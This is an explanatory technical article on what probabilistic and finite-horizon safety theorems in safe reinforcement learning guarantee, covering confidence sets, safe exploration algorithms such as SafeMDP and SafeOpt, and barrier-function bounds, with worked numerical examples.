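# Finite-horizon probabilistic safety guarantees for learning agents: what they promise and what they do not

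## What a finite-horizon safety theorem states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This suits a video game, which can be restarted after a mistake, much better than it suits a robot beside a drop or a program that can delete files, where a single mistake may be irreversible. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such mistakes rare, and some of its methods come with a proof. Most of these proofs conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent avoids unsafe states for T steps.

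That sentence is easy to misread because its terms mean different things in different papers. The probability may be over the data the agent learned from, the events that follow once it is running, or both. A step may be a robot's move, a tool call or a policy update. The same Greek letter can also stand for different quantities.

### The model underneath

Nearly all of these theorems model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) defines a policy broadly, as a map from the whole path so far to a probability distribution over the available actions, so the agent's choices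 can depend on the past and can be random.

The designer then declares an unsafe set U. For a robot this may be every position below the edge of a platform; for a software agent, every state in which an irreversible command has already run. Harm that the designer left out of U is outside the theorem altogether. The last ingredient is the horizon T, the number of steps that the guarantee covers. A start s₀, a policy π and the transition probabilities P together determine one number, the risk of a run:

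risk(π) = Pr( s_t ∈ U for some t ≤ T )

The theorem concerns the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) counts a policy as safe only if, with high probability, the states at times 0 to T all lie in the safe set. This is a much stronger requirement than high-probability safety at each step separately. If each of 100 independent steps is safe with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are safe is only about 0.37.

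### One theorem, clause by clause

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, study software agents in which a language model picks tool calls. They put a shield between the model and its environment, a filter that blocks certain calls in certain states, and they use logs of past runs to bound the risk that remains. Their main theorem has the form

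Pr_data [ risk(π) ≤ ε for every policy π that respects the shield ] ≥ 1 − δ

A finite-horizon safety theorem states its assumptions before its formula, and the formula is guaranteed to hold only if they are true. Among other things, the state description must include everything that affects the next state, and the list of possible results of each call must be complete.

The part in brackets is a claim about the world, namely that the chance of an unsafe event within T steps of the given start is at most ε. The horizon here counts executed calls, so a call that the shield blocks does not use up a step. The bound does not cover calls after the T-th. "For every policy" means that the bound holds for the worst behaviour the shield permits, whichever language model is behind the shield.

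The part of the statement outside the brackets is about the data. The logs are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make a dangerous action look harmless. The failure parameter δ is an upper bound on the probability of drawing logs so misleading that the bracketed claim is false.

Suppose 100 teams each collect their own logs from the same environment and each compute a certificate with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. On average, at most five teams will get a false certificate, and no team can tell from its logs whether its own is false. If a team with a true certificate runs its agent on 1,000 tasks, on average up to ten of them may still end in an unsafe state. A team therefore cannot tell whether its certificate is true just from seeing an unsafe outcome or a period without one.

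Before the logs exist, the total chance of harm is at most δ + (1 − δ)ε, which is 5.95% for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Lowering ε to one in a million reduces this bound only to about 5%, so quoting a very small ε without its δ gives a false impression of precision.

Some theorems need only one of the two parameters. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers an agent exploring terrain of unknown safety. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, and the only randomness is noise in its measurements of the ground. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is safe at every step, with no time limit. It needs no ε because misleading measurements are the only chance event that could make the agent unsafe.

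By contrast, the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assumes that the designer already knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety, so the theorem needs no δ to account for unrepresentative data. The only remaining uncertainty is chance in the world, and the theorem limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to a threshold p. The paper also uses ε, but for a numerical error in a preliminary calculation.

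Other papers use the letters differently. Chen and Paternain write δ for the risk level. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled trajectories to bound the probability of a violation from above and below. In that paper δ is the confidence itself, so a large δ is desirable.

| Work | Symbol for the risk level (ε here) | Symbol for the failure parameter (δ here) | Horizon |
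|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | ε | δ | T executed tool calls |
| Murali and colleagues | none | δ | all steps |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | p | none | all steps |
| Chen and Paternain | δ | none | T steps |
| Prashant and Easwaran | ε₁, ε₂ | 1 − δ | one episode of H steps |

### Four kinds of guarantee

Under a worst-case guarantee, the agent does not enter U within the horizon for any disturbance or model in a set that the designer specifies in advance. The guarantee involves no probability, and the only uncertainty is whether the set is large enough to include the real disturbance or model.

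A weaker guarantee requires only that the probability of a trajectory containing an unsafe event is at most ε, written risk(π) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01, on average at most one run in a hundred contains an unsafe event.

An expected-cost guarantee instead limits an average. The designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event and requires that E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the limit. Most work in safe reinforcement learning uses this form. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks around it. A robot incurs cost by entering a hazard zone or knocking over a vase, and they compared algorithms under a limit of 25 per episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats 25 as the suite's native limit.

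Suppose that each violation costs 1. An agent that commits exactly 25 violations in every episode then meets the limit, as does an agent that commits one in every episode, although neither ever completes an episode without a violation. Ji and colleagues apply the rule this way when they count an algorithm as compliant on one navigation task with an average cost of 0.91 times the limit, or about 23 per episode.

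An algorithm can keep its average cost below a limit and still have violations in many episodes. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained robots on the same suite with zero cost as the target, and measured both the average cost and the share of episodes without violations. On the harder car navigation task, their own algorithm had an average cost of 18, well under 25, but only 66% of its episodes were free of violations. An older method, TRPO-Lagrangian, had an average cost of 6.3 on a task with a speed limit for a swimming robot, but only about a third of its episodes were free of violations, though its results varied widely across five training runs.

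Wagner and colleagues accept average costs for things like wear on a machine or drain on a battery, where some is acceptable if it stays low, but not for collisions with people. Even for collisions, an average has a practical advantage, because costs that add up step by step give a steadier training signal. Chen and Paternain explain that the probability of a fully safe trajectory depends on the whole episode at once, so estimates of how to improve it are very noisy, especially over long horizons.

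An average can also imply a bound on probability if the budget is very small. Every unsafe trajectory contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Chen and Paternain use this to turn an expected-cost constraint into a per-trajectory guarantee. For ε = 0.01, the budget has to be 0.01 violations per episode, which is 2,500 times stricter than a budget of 25. This can be stricter than necessary. A policy that spends ten steps in the unsafe set in one episode out of 200 has a risk of 0.005, which is below ε, but its expected count of 0.05 exceeds the budget.

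There are measures in between. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) requires the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to stay within the budget. An agent with no violations in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth has a mean of 25 but a tail average of 250, so it fails this test. The agent with 25 violations in every episode stays within the budget on both the mean and the tail average.

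The fourth kind of guarantee is any of the above that holds only with confidence 1 − δ. At that confidence, Murali and colleagues prove complete safety, and Baheri and Wei prove a bound on trajectory risk. Guarantees on expected cost can also take this form. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) gives a probability that every policy in a run of H successive updates satisfies its constraints. The horizon H counts updates, and a policy that satisfies its constraints may still have bad episodes.

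### Safe for every model in the set

Most proofs of guarantees with a δ share two steps. In the first, statistical step, the learner uses data to build a confidence set C, a set of models of the world that contains the true model M* with probability at least 1 − δ. The second step is deductive. The agent uses only policies that are safe for every model in C, so if M* is in C, those policies are safe in reality. The argument can therefore fail only if M* is outside C, which happens with probability at most δ.

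In Murali and colleagues' work, the set is an interval around the estimated safety of each patch of ground. In Baheri and Wei's, it is a ball of probability distributions around the observed frequencies of each action's results. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) estimates the probability of being safe at each moment of a planned trajectory, subtracts an allowance for error, and selects the trajectory only if the result never drops below 1 − ε.

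All the estimates have to be right at once, because a learning agent favours states where its estimates look good, and those are the states where the estimates are most likely to be wrong in its favour. A 95% confidence interval for a single state chosen in advance doesn't protect against this. When C covers every state simultaneously, the agent can choose its policy after seeing the data. Baheri and Wei prove such a result for their shield, so they can design it from the same logs they use to certify it.

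To be safe for every model in C, the agent must keep a margin between what it does and what would be unsafe. This margin comes in three forms. A distance margin keeps the agent's position away from the unsafe set, for example when the agent explores unknown terrain. Slack in a constraint makes the learner aim for a stricter limit than the required one, which helps when every policy during training must comply. An allowance for model error enlarges C beyond what sampling noise requires, which a certificate for tool-using agents may need.

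### A robot beside a ledge

A robot has made 1,000 logged moves beside a ledge without slipping. Assume the moves are independent and each has the same unknown slip probability p. If an engineer took the observed slip frequency, zero, as the true value of p, they would certify the robot as safe for any number of moves.

The confidence set gives a more cautious answer. If the slip probability is p, a clean log of 1,000 moves has probability (1 − p)^1000. At δ = 0.05, the set contains every p for which this is at least 0.05, which is every p up to about 0.003. So the slip probability is at most 0.3% per move, with 95% confidence.

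The next step is to calculate the future risk under the worst model in the set, p = 0.003. The chance of at least one slip in k further moves is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is about 3% over 10 moves. Over 1,000 moves it is 95%, because this model had a 5% chance of getting through the first 1,000 moves without a slip and has the same chance of getting through the next 1,000. This is not evidence that the robot will fall. Its true slip probability may be zero, but the log is too short to rule out one as high as 0.003.

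The union bound is a cruder calculation that gives nearly the same answer over short horizons. By this rule, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which for the robot is k × 0.3%. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, which is why it is used so often in proofs.

| Further moves | Largest risk, exact calculation | Union bound |
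|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | 59% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 299% (vacuous) |

The rule loses little precision while the total is small. Past about 334 moves, it gives an upper bound above 1, which is valid but uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Certifying the robot for 1,000 further moves at a risk of 1% would take about 298,000 logged moves without a slip. Raising the confidence takes much less additional data than lowering the risk or extending the horizon. For a clean log of n moves, the upper limit on p is roughly ln(1/δ)/n. With n = 1,000, cutting δ by a factor of fifty, from 0.05 to 0.001, raises the limit only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

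The limit also depends on the choice of inequality. Baheri and Wei build their sets with one that is looser because it works for actions with any number of possible results and at any observed frequencies. Applied to the robot's log, it would put the limit at about 4.3% per move and the risk over ten further moves at about 36%.

Proofs use the union bound on both kinds of probability. *RECREG* (2026) applies it to the probability of events in the world. Its shield lets the learner act at step t only after checking that the risk of later harm, with a known safe policy to fall back on, is below a limit ε_t. The chance of reaching an unsafe state by any given step is then below the sum of the limits so far. A designer can set every limit to ε/T, or halve the limit at each step so that the sum never exceeds ε. Halving the limits soon leaves the learner with almost no freedom.

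Applying the union bound to the data either divides δ among the possible failures or multiplies it by their number. Baheri and Wei give each of R state–action pairs a failure probability of δ/R, so the total is δ. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* gives a probability of at least 1 − 2qHδ that all policies over H updates meet q constraints. With one constraint, 100 updates and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. An overall confidence of 95% requires δ = 0.00025, and a smaller δ requires more episodes of data.

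### When the δ event occurs

If the true model lies outside the confidence set, the logical half of the proof does not apply. The theorem limits how often this happens but not the risk when it does, which may be slightly above ε or as high as 1.

In the ledge example, the certificate is more likely to be wrong by a little than by a lot. If the chance of a slip were 0.5% per move, 1,000 moves would pass without a slip about 0.7% of the time, and the risk over ten further moves would be 5%, above the certified limit of 3%. If the chance were 2% per move, 1,000 moves would pass without a slip only about twice in a billion attempts. This pattern follows from the independence of the moves. The guarantee does not include it, and other settings may have nothing similar.

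An agent may also be unable to recover from the error. The exploration method of Murali and colleagues never shrinks its certified region, which is efficient as long as the intervals are right. If noise leads the method to certify a dangerous area even once, the theorem does not rule out repeated visits by the agent.

Agents that rely on the same logs also share failures of this kind, because they rely on the same confidence set. Accidents in separate runs, by contrast, can be independent. If 1,000 agents rely on one certificate with δ = 0.05, the bound holds for all of them with probability at least 95%, and otherwise it may be false for all of them at once. The 5% does not mean that the bound fails for 50 agents and holds for the other 950.

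## Safe exploration with an unknown safety function

A safety guarantee is easiest to prove when the agent knows exactly where each move leads and only the safety of each place is unknown. A rover on Mars is roughly in this position. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses the Mars Science Laboratory rover as its example. The rover can travel 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth, and a slope steeper than 30° may damage it.

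The SafeMDP algorithm represents safety by an unknown function g. A state s is safe if g(s) ≥ h, where the designer sets the threshold h. The agent gets noisy measurements of g as it moves, and must infer from these which states are safe before it enters them.

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for problems such as tuning a robot's controller. SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified as safe, but a rover has to drive to its next location, so it also needs a safe route.

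### Estimating safety from noisy measurements

SafeMDP estimates g with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of g at two states are related. Given the measurements so far, the Gaussian process assigns a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) to every state, including states the agent has never visited. The standard deviation is small near measured states and larger far from them. The confidence interval for g(s) is μ(s) ± √β · σ(s).

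The scaling factor β has to be large enough for the interval to contain g at every state and after every measurement. Turchetta and colleagues take it from an earlier theorem:

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about g. The kernel assigns each function a norm (the "reproducing kernel Hilbert space" norm), which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. B is an upper limit on the square of g's norm, and the designer has to know B in advance.

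The formula gives very wide intervals. With δ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1, the second term is already about 8,000 at the first measurement, so the interval extends about 90 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

Murali and colleagues keep the overall scheme of SafeMDP but replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Their interval depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which g can change with distance. If the average uses measurements up to a distance λ away, those measurements can differ from g(s) by as much as Lλ, even without noise. For N equally weighted measurements, the interval extends to each side by

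Lλ + (σ√(1+N)/N) · √(2 ln(2|S|√(1+N)/δ))

where σ is now the noise level of the measurements and |S| is the number of states. In their test on a grid of 400 cells, they set L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The half-width is then about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and more data can never bring it below 0.08. A much smaller δ costs little here too. At δ = 0.001, the half-width after ten measurements would be 0.15.

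This version needs no norm bound. It also takes much less computation, because a new measurement changes the estimates only at nearby states, whereas the number of operations needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

### Certifying a new state

Both algorithms need a safe start, a set of states that the designer knows to be safe, because without one even the first move could be fatal. From there they extend the certified region by one rule. Let l(s′) be the lower end of the interval at a certified state s′, and let d(s, s′) be the distance from s′ to a new state s. The new state passes the safety test if

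l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

The term L · d(s, s′) is the distance margin. It allows for the largest possible drop in safety between the two states.

Suppose the lower bound on safety at s′ is 0.8, L is 0.1 per unit of distance and the threshold h is 0.5. Safety must fall by at least 0.3 to reach h, which takes at least three units, so every state up to three units away passes. The table shows what happens if the interval is wider or the designer uses a different L, while the true L remains 0.1.

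| Lower bound at s′ | L used | Certified distance | Lowest possible safety value at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 units | 0.5 |
| 0.6 (wider interval) | 0.1 | 1 unit | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 (too high) | 1.5 units | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 (too low) | 6 units | 0.2 (unsafe) |

The agent explores less but stays safe if an interval is wide or L is too high. If L is too low, the agent may enter unsafe states even when all its intervals are correct. The failure parameter δ does not cover this error, since the theorem assumes that L is right.

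The proof is by induction. The safe start is safe by assumption. Suppose that every state certified so far is safe and that the algorithm now adds s because of its distance from s′. If the interval at s′ is correct, g(s′) is at least l(s′). By the definition of L, g(s) cannot be lower than g(s′) by more than L · d(s, s′). Therefore

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

and the new state is safe as well. At the edge of the certified region, the proof may guarantee a value of only h, which leaves no slack for a further step. The agent has to collect more measurements before it can extend the region again.

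A safe state can still leave the agent stuck. For example, a rover may be able to drive into a crater with a level floor but not back out. Both algorithms therefore add a state to the certified region only if the agent can reach it in one move from that region and return there through states that pass the safety test. To choose where to measure next, they consider the certified states where a good result could extend the region and select the one with the widest interval. The agent then takes the shortest certified path to it.

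### Why one δ covers all time

SafeMDP's guarantee, like that of Murali and colleagues, has no time limit. The moves are deterministic and g doesn't change, so once the agent has correctly certified a region, taking more steps inside it adds no risk. If the moves were random, each step could take the agent somewhere it did not intend to go.

The induction works at every step if every interval is correct at all states and after all measurements. To ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ, Murali and colleagues use the union bound to divide δ among the states and between two unknown functions, safety and reward. With 400 states and δ = 0.05, each of the 800 state-function pairs gets a failure probability of 0.0000625. They can't also divide δ equally among the time steps, because the number of steps is unlimited. Instead they use an inequality for supermartingales (random sequences whose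 expected next value is never above the current one), which bounds the estimation error at a given state for all times at once. The resulting interval has a factor of √(1+N) inside a logarithm, and the logarithm grows slowly enough that the interval still narrows as data accumulate.

### Tests on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, on a height map of a real 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The area included a hill too steep for the rover and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They set the safety threshold at a slope of 25°, below the rover's limit of 30°. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move.

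The alternatives show what each part of the algorithm contributes. Without the requirement to return, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that measured wherever uncertainty was highest, without trying to extend the certified region, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

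However, the theorem doesn't cover these results. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which by their formula gives an interval of only 1.4 standard deviations on each side. They say they were aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, and wanted to show that less conservative settings can be safe in practice. They also certified moves directly from the intervals and used L only to choose where to measure. They had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration, which a rover on its first drive could not do by trial and error.

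Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method that Wachi and Sui published in 2020. On the grid of 400 cells with random safety values, neither method entered an unsafe state. The new algorithm needed more iterations, but its computing time stayed nearly flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply.

They then used a Martian height map with a slope limit of 29°. Their algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe and SNO-MDP certified 674. The first count is hard to interpret because they describe the map as a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, and one-sixth of those are unsafe. Until they explain the count, the claim that their algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states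 is in doubt.

The Mars run is also weak evidence for the safety theorem. Murali and colleagues reused L = 0.08 from the random grid and report no check that the terrain satisfies it. Safety on this map is minus the tangent of the slope, so if neighbouring cells are one unit apart, a change in slope from 20° to 25° between them exceeds the limit. The run had no violations, but an algorithm that failed in 5% of runs would usually pass a test on one map too.

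### When β is a rule of thumb

It was not unusual for Turchetta and colleagues to fix β at 2. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt and its variants, which search for the best setting of a system while trying only safe ones. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the β required by the theorem with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. In this work, β multiplies the standard deviation directly, so β = 2 means two standard deviations.

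One difficulty is that the theoretical intervals were often too wide to allow any exploration. Another is finding an upper bound on the function's norm. An engineer may know how quickly a machine's performance changes when someone turns a dial, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive an upper bound from such knowledge in realistic cases. The many known formulas for the norm generally require exact values of the function or give only lower bounds.

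To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, the function left this band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. They also checked parts of the range where they had taken no measurements, so not every such error would have led SafeOpt to try an unsafe setting.

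They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. In the table, a run counts as unsafe if any of its trials is unsafe. Performance is scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's true maximum is 100%. The last row shows LoSBO, the alternative they propose.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
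|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, most functions rarely led to unsafe trials, which may explain why users of SafeOpt have reported success with this rule. But the theorem's guarantee covers every function that meets its assumptions, and users cannot know in advance whether theirs is one that often leads to unsafe trials. In the second row, where Fiedler and colleagues set δ = 0.01, unsafe trials occurred in an average of 0.86% of runs, which would satisfy that limit, but the worst function led to them in more than 13% of runs.

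With the correct norm bound, none of the million runs was unsafe, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed about 10,000. But the method was so cautious that nearly a third of the runs never got beyond the starting point. Doubling the bound as a precaution left more than two-thirds of them stuck there. A user who doesn't know the norm can't tell whether a given bound is too low to be safe or too high to be useful.

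Even a correct norm bound does not ensure safety if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a kernel that assumed the function varied over distances four times as long as it did. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. The two figures can't both be right, since the average over all functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, but both are far above 1%.

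### Doing without the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, restores the guarantee by calculating β from a newer and tighter theorem, but it still needs the norm bound. The table rows with a norm bound use this method.

The second is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. To decide what is safe, it uses L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. If a measurement at x′ gives the value y, the true value there is at least y − E, and a new setting x is safe if

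y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

With a measurement of 0.85, an error limit of 0.05 and L = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.8, and the algorithm certifies settings up to three units away, as in the earlier example. The induction is the same, but no step can fail by chance, so the result is a worst-case guarantee with no δ. Users can set β however they like, because it now affects only how well the algorithm explores. However, the proof requires a strict limit on the noise, which the bell-shaped noise in many statistical models doesn't have. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, and they suspect that in some unusual cases it doesn't.

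In their tests, LoSBO was safe in every run and also found better settings. But they calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the tests don't show what happens when a user's L is too low. In practice L has to come from another source, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Murali and colleagues argue that L is more intuitive to estimate from data than the norm. The 2024 work rejects estimating L from data where no violation is acceptable, because the measurements needed would themselves have to be safe. This objection seems right for the first run on a new system, though data from earlier safe operation could show that a proposed L is too low.

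In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm of the safety function. Their algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as the bound. They prove that, with confidence 1 − κ, every trial is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed probability that the norm estimate is too low. For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 64 random functions are enough, and a computer can generate them without running trials on the real system.

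They tested the method on simulated robots and on a real inverted pendulum, where it improved on existing methods. However, the theorem adds the assumption that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The designer chooses how to generate those functions, including the range of their random coefficients, and nothing guarantees that the real system resembles them. The designer therefore has to guess what kinds of functions are typical instead of guessing the norm directly. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also obtains a guarantee with both a probability and a confidence level, for different kinds of measurement noise, but still relies on the norm.

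Another approach adjusts β during the run. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that makes the algorithm more cautious when violations become too frequent. The method aims to keep the proportion of unsafe trials below a user-chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, five unsafe trials out of 100 are acceptable. That may suit a task where a failed trial only wastes time, but it is a much weaker promise than SafeOpt's. It is no help to a rover that could be lost on its first mistake.

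Despite these alternatives, most practical applications still follow the rule of thumb and set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026). Menn and colleagues have used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller, but the review cautions that finding an upper limit on L is "not trivial" in practice.

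## Random dynamics: why the guarantee weakens with time

SafeMDP's guarantee could cover all future steps because every move led exactly where the agent expected. Wind, wheel slip or an unreliable tool removes that certainty. Suppose that in every safe state, whatever the agent does, the next step is unsafe with probability at least p. The risk then compounds as it did for the robot beside the ledge, so

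Pr(safe for T steps) ≤ (1 − p)^T

This limit tends to zero as T grows, however small p is. More data would not help, because learning about the world does not change p. A guarantee of 99% safety for all time would be false in such a world, so the theorem has to specify a finite horizon.

### How fast survival decays

Few real systems are dangerous in every state. A robot in the middle of a platform cannot fall in the next step, but it may drift to the edge and fall from there. Suppose that at each step, a robot in the middle stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. A robot at the edge returns to the middle with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.1.

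Let Z(t, x) be the probability of surviving t steps from x. To survive t + 1 steps, the robot has to survive one step and then t more from wherever it lands:

Z(t+1, middle) = 0.9 · Z(t, middle) + 0.1 · Z(t, edge)

Z(t+1, edge) = 0.5 · Z(t, middle) + 0.4 · Z(t, edge)

| Steps | Survival from the middle | Survival from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% |
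| 100 | 23% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.07% | 0.06% |

After the first few steps, both probabilities shrink by a factor of about 0.985 per step, and the edge stays about 85% as safe as the middle. The factor 0.985 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of four coefficients in the two equations. It is an eigenvalue because applying the equations to the values 1 for the middle and 0.85 for the edge multiplies both by roughly 0.985.

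Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, extend this calculation to robots with continuous states. For large t,

Z(t, x) ≈ c · φ(x) · γ^t

where c is a constant, φ(x) measures how safe a start at x is relative to other starts, and γ is the largest eigenvalue. The policy and the dynamics determine γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every start. The formula requires that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. It also requires a gap between γ and the other eigenvalues, so that their influence dies out. In the platform example the other eigenvalue is 0.31, which is why the pattern appears so soon.

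If the eigenvalue γ is below 1, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every start. Some earlier methods tried to learn this infinite-horizon probability, but Jang and colleagues object that it is typically zero everywhere, so it cannot distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. γ still distinguishes them, because it determines how quickly the chance of survival falls. That chance halves about every 700 steps when γ = 0.999 and about every 7,000 steps when γ = 0.9999.

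The exact eigenvalue would also give a guarantee. If φ is scaled so that its largest value is 1, then Z(t, x) ≥ φ(x) · γ^t at every t. For 100 steps from the middle of the platform, this lower bound is 23.0%, and the true value is 23.5%. But EigenSafe trains a neural network to estimate γ and φ from recorded moves. The estimates are useful for choosing actions, but they are not a certificate because they have no δ or error bound.

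Jang and colleagues tested them on a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They recorded 150 successful and 203 failed attempts by a human operator, then trained one network to imitate the operator and another to score the safety of each action. At each step the imitator proposed 50 actions and the arm carried out one. The arm did best when it took the action with the tenth-highest safety score, spilling or colliding less often than when it was controlled by an imitator trained only on the successful attempts. Always taking the top-scoring action worked less well, probably because the highest scores often went to actions unlike any in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials. Even if all 20 were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

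### The stochastic barrier bound

An older method gives a proven bound without any eigenvalue. The designer looks for a function B of the state, called a stochastic barrier function, with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

The risk over T steps is then at most

B(start) + cT

To prove this, we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. B then stays constant in that run, so the average of B over all runs still rises by at most c per step and is at most B(start) + cT after T steps. B is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and never below 0 in the others, so by Markov's inequality the proportion of unsafe runs cannot exceed the average of B.

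Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from the centre of a walkway whose edges are each 10 metres from the centre. At each step a gust pushes it about 32 centimetres left or right with equal probability, so the variance of the push is 0.1 square metres. Let B(x) = x²/100, where x is the distance from the centre, so that B is 1 at the edges and 0.01 at the start. A push with mean zero raises the average of x² by its variance, so c = 0.1/100 = 0.001.

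| Steps | Barrier bound on the risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | about 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 101% (vacuous) | about 62% |

The bound rises linearly and becomes vacuous at 990 steps, when the robot still has a fair chance of being on the walkway. At 50 steps it is already more than a thousand times too high. The bound is loose because it uses only the average of B. Markov's inequality must hold even in the worst case with that average, where most runs have B = 0 and the rest are exactly at the edge.

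If a designer can find a function with c = 0, the bound no longer depends on the horizon, and the risk is at most B(start) for all time. Such a function doesn't help on the walkway, because the robot will eventually reach an edge with probability 1, so B(start) would have to be at least 1.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces this bound to Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*, and also cites Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake's 2012 work on verifying nonlinear systems over a finite time as an early foundation. The original method assumes that the designer knows the distribution of the gusts, because the average rise in B can't be calculated without it.

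### Replacing the distribution with samples

Wu and colleagues assume that the designer knows the dynamics, meaning exactly where a given disturbance would take the system from a given state. The designer does not know the distribution of the disturbances and has only M independent samples from it. The resulting guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning they have both a δ and a risk level, like Baheri and Wei's certificate.

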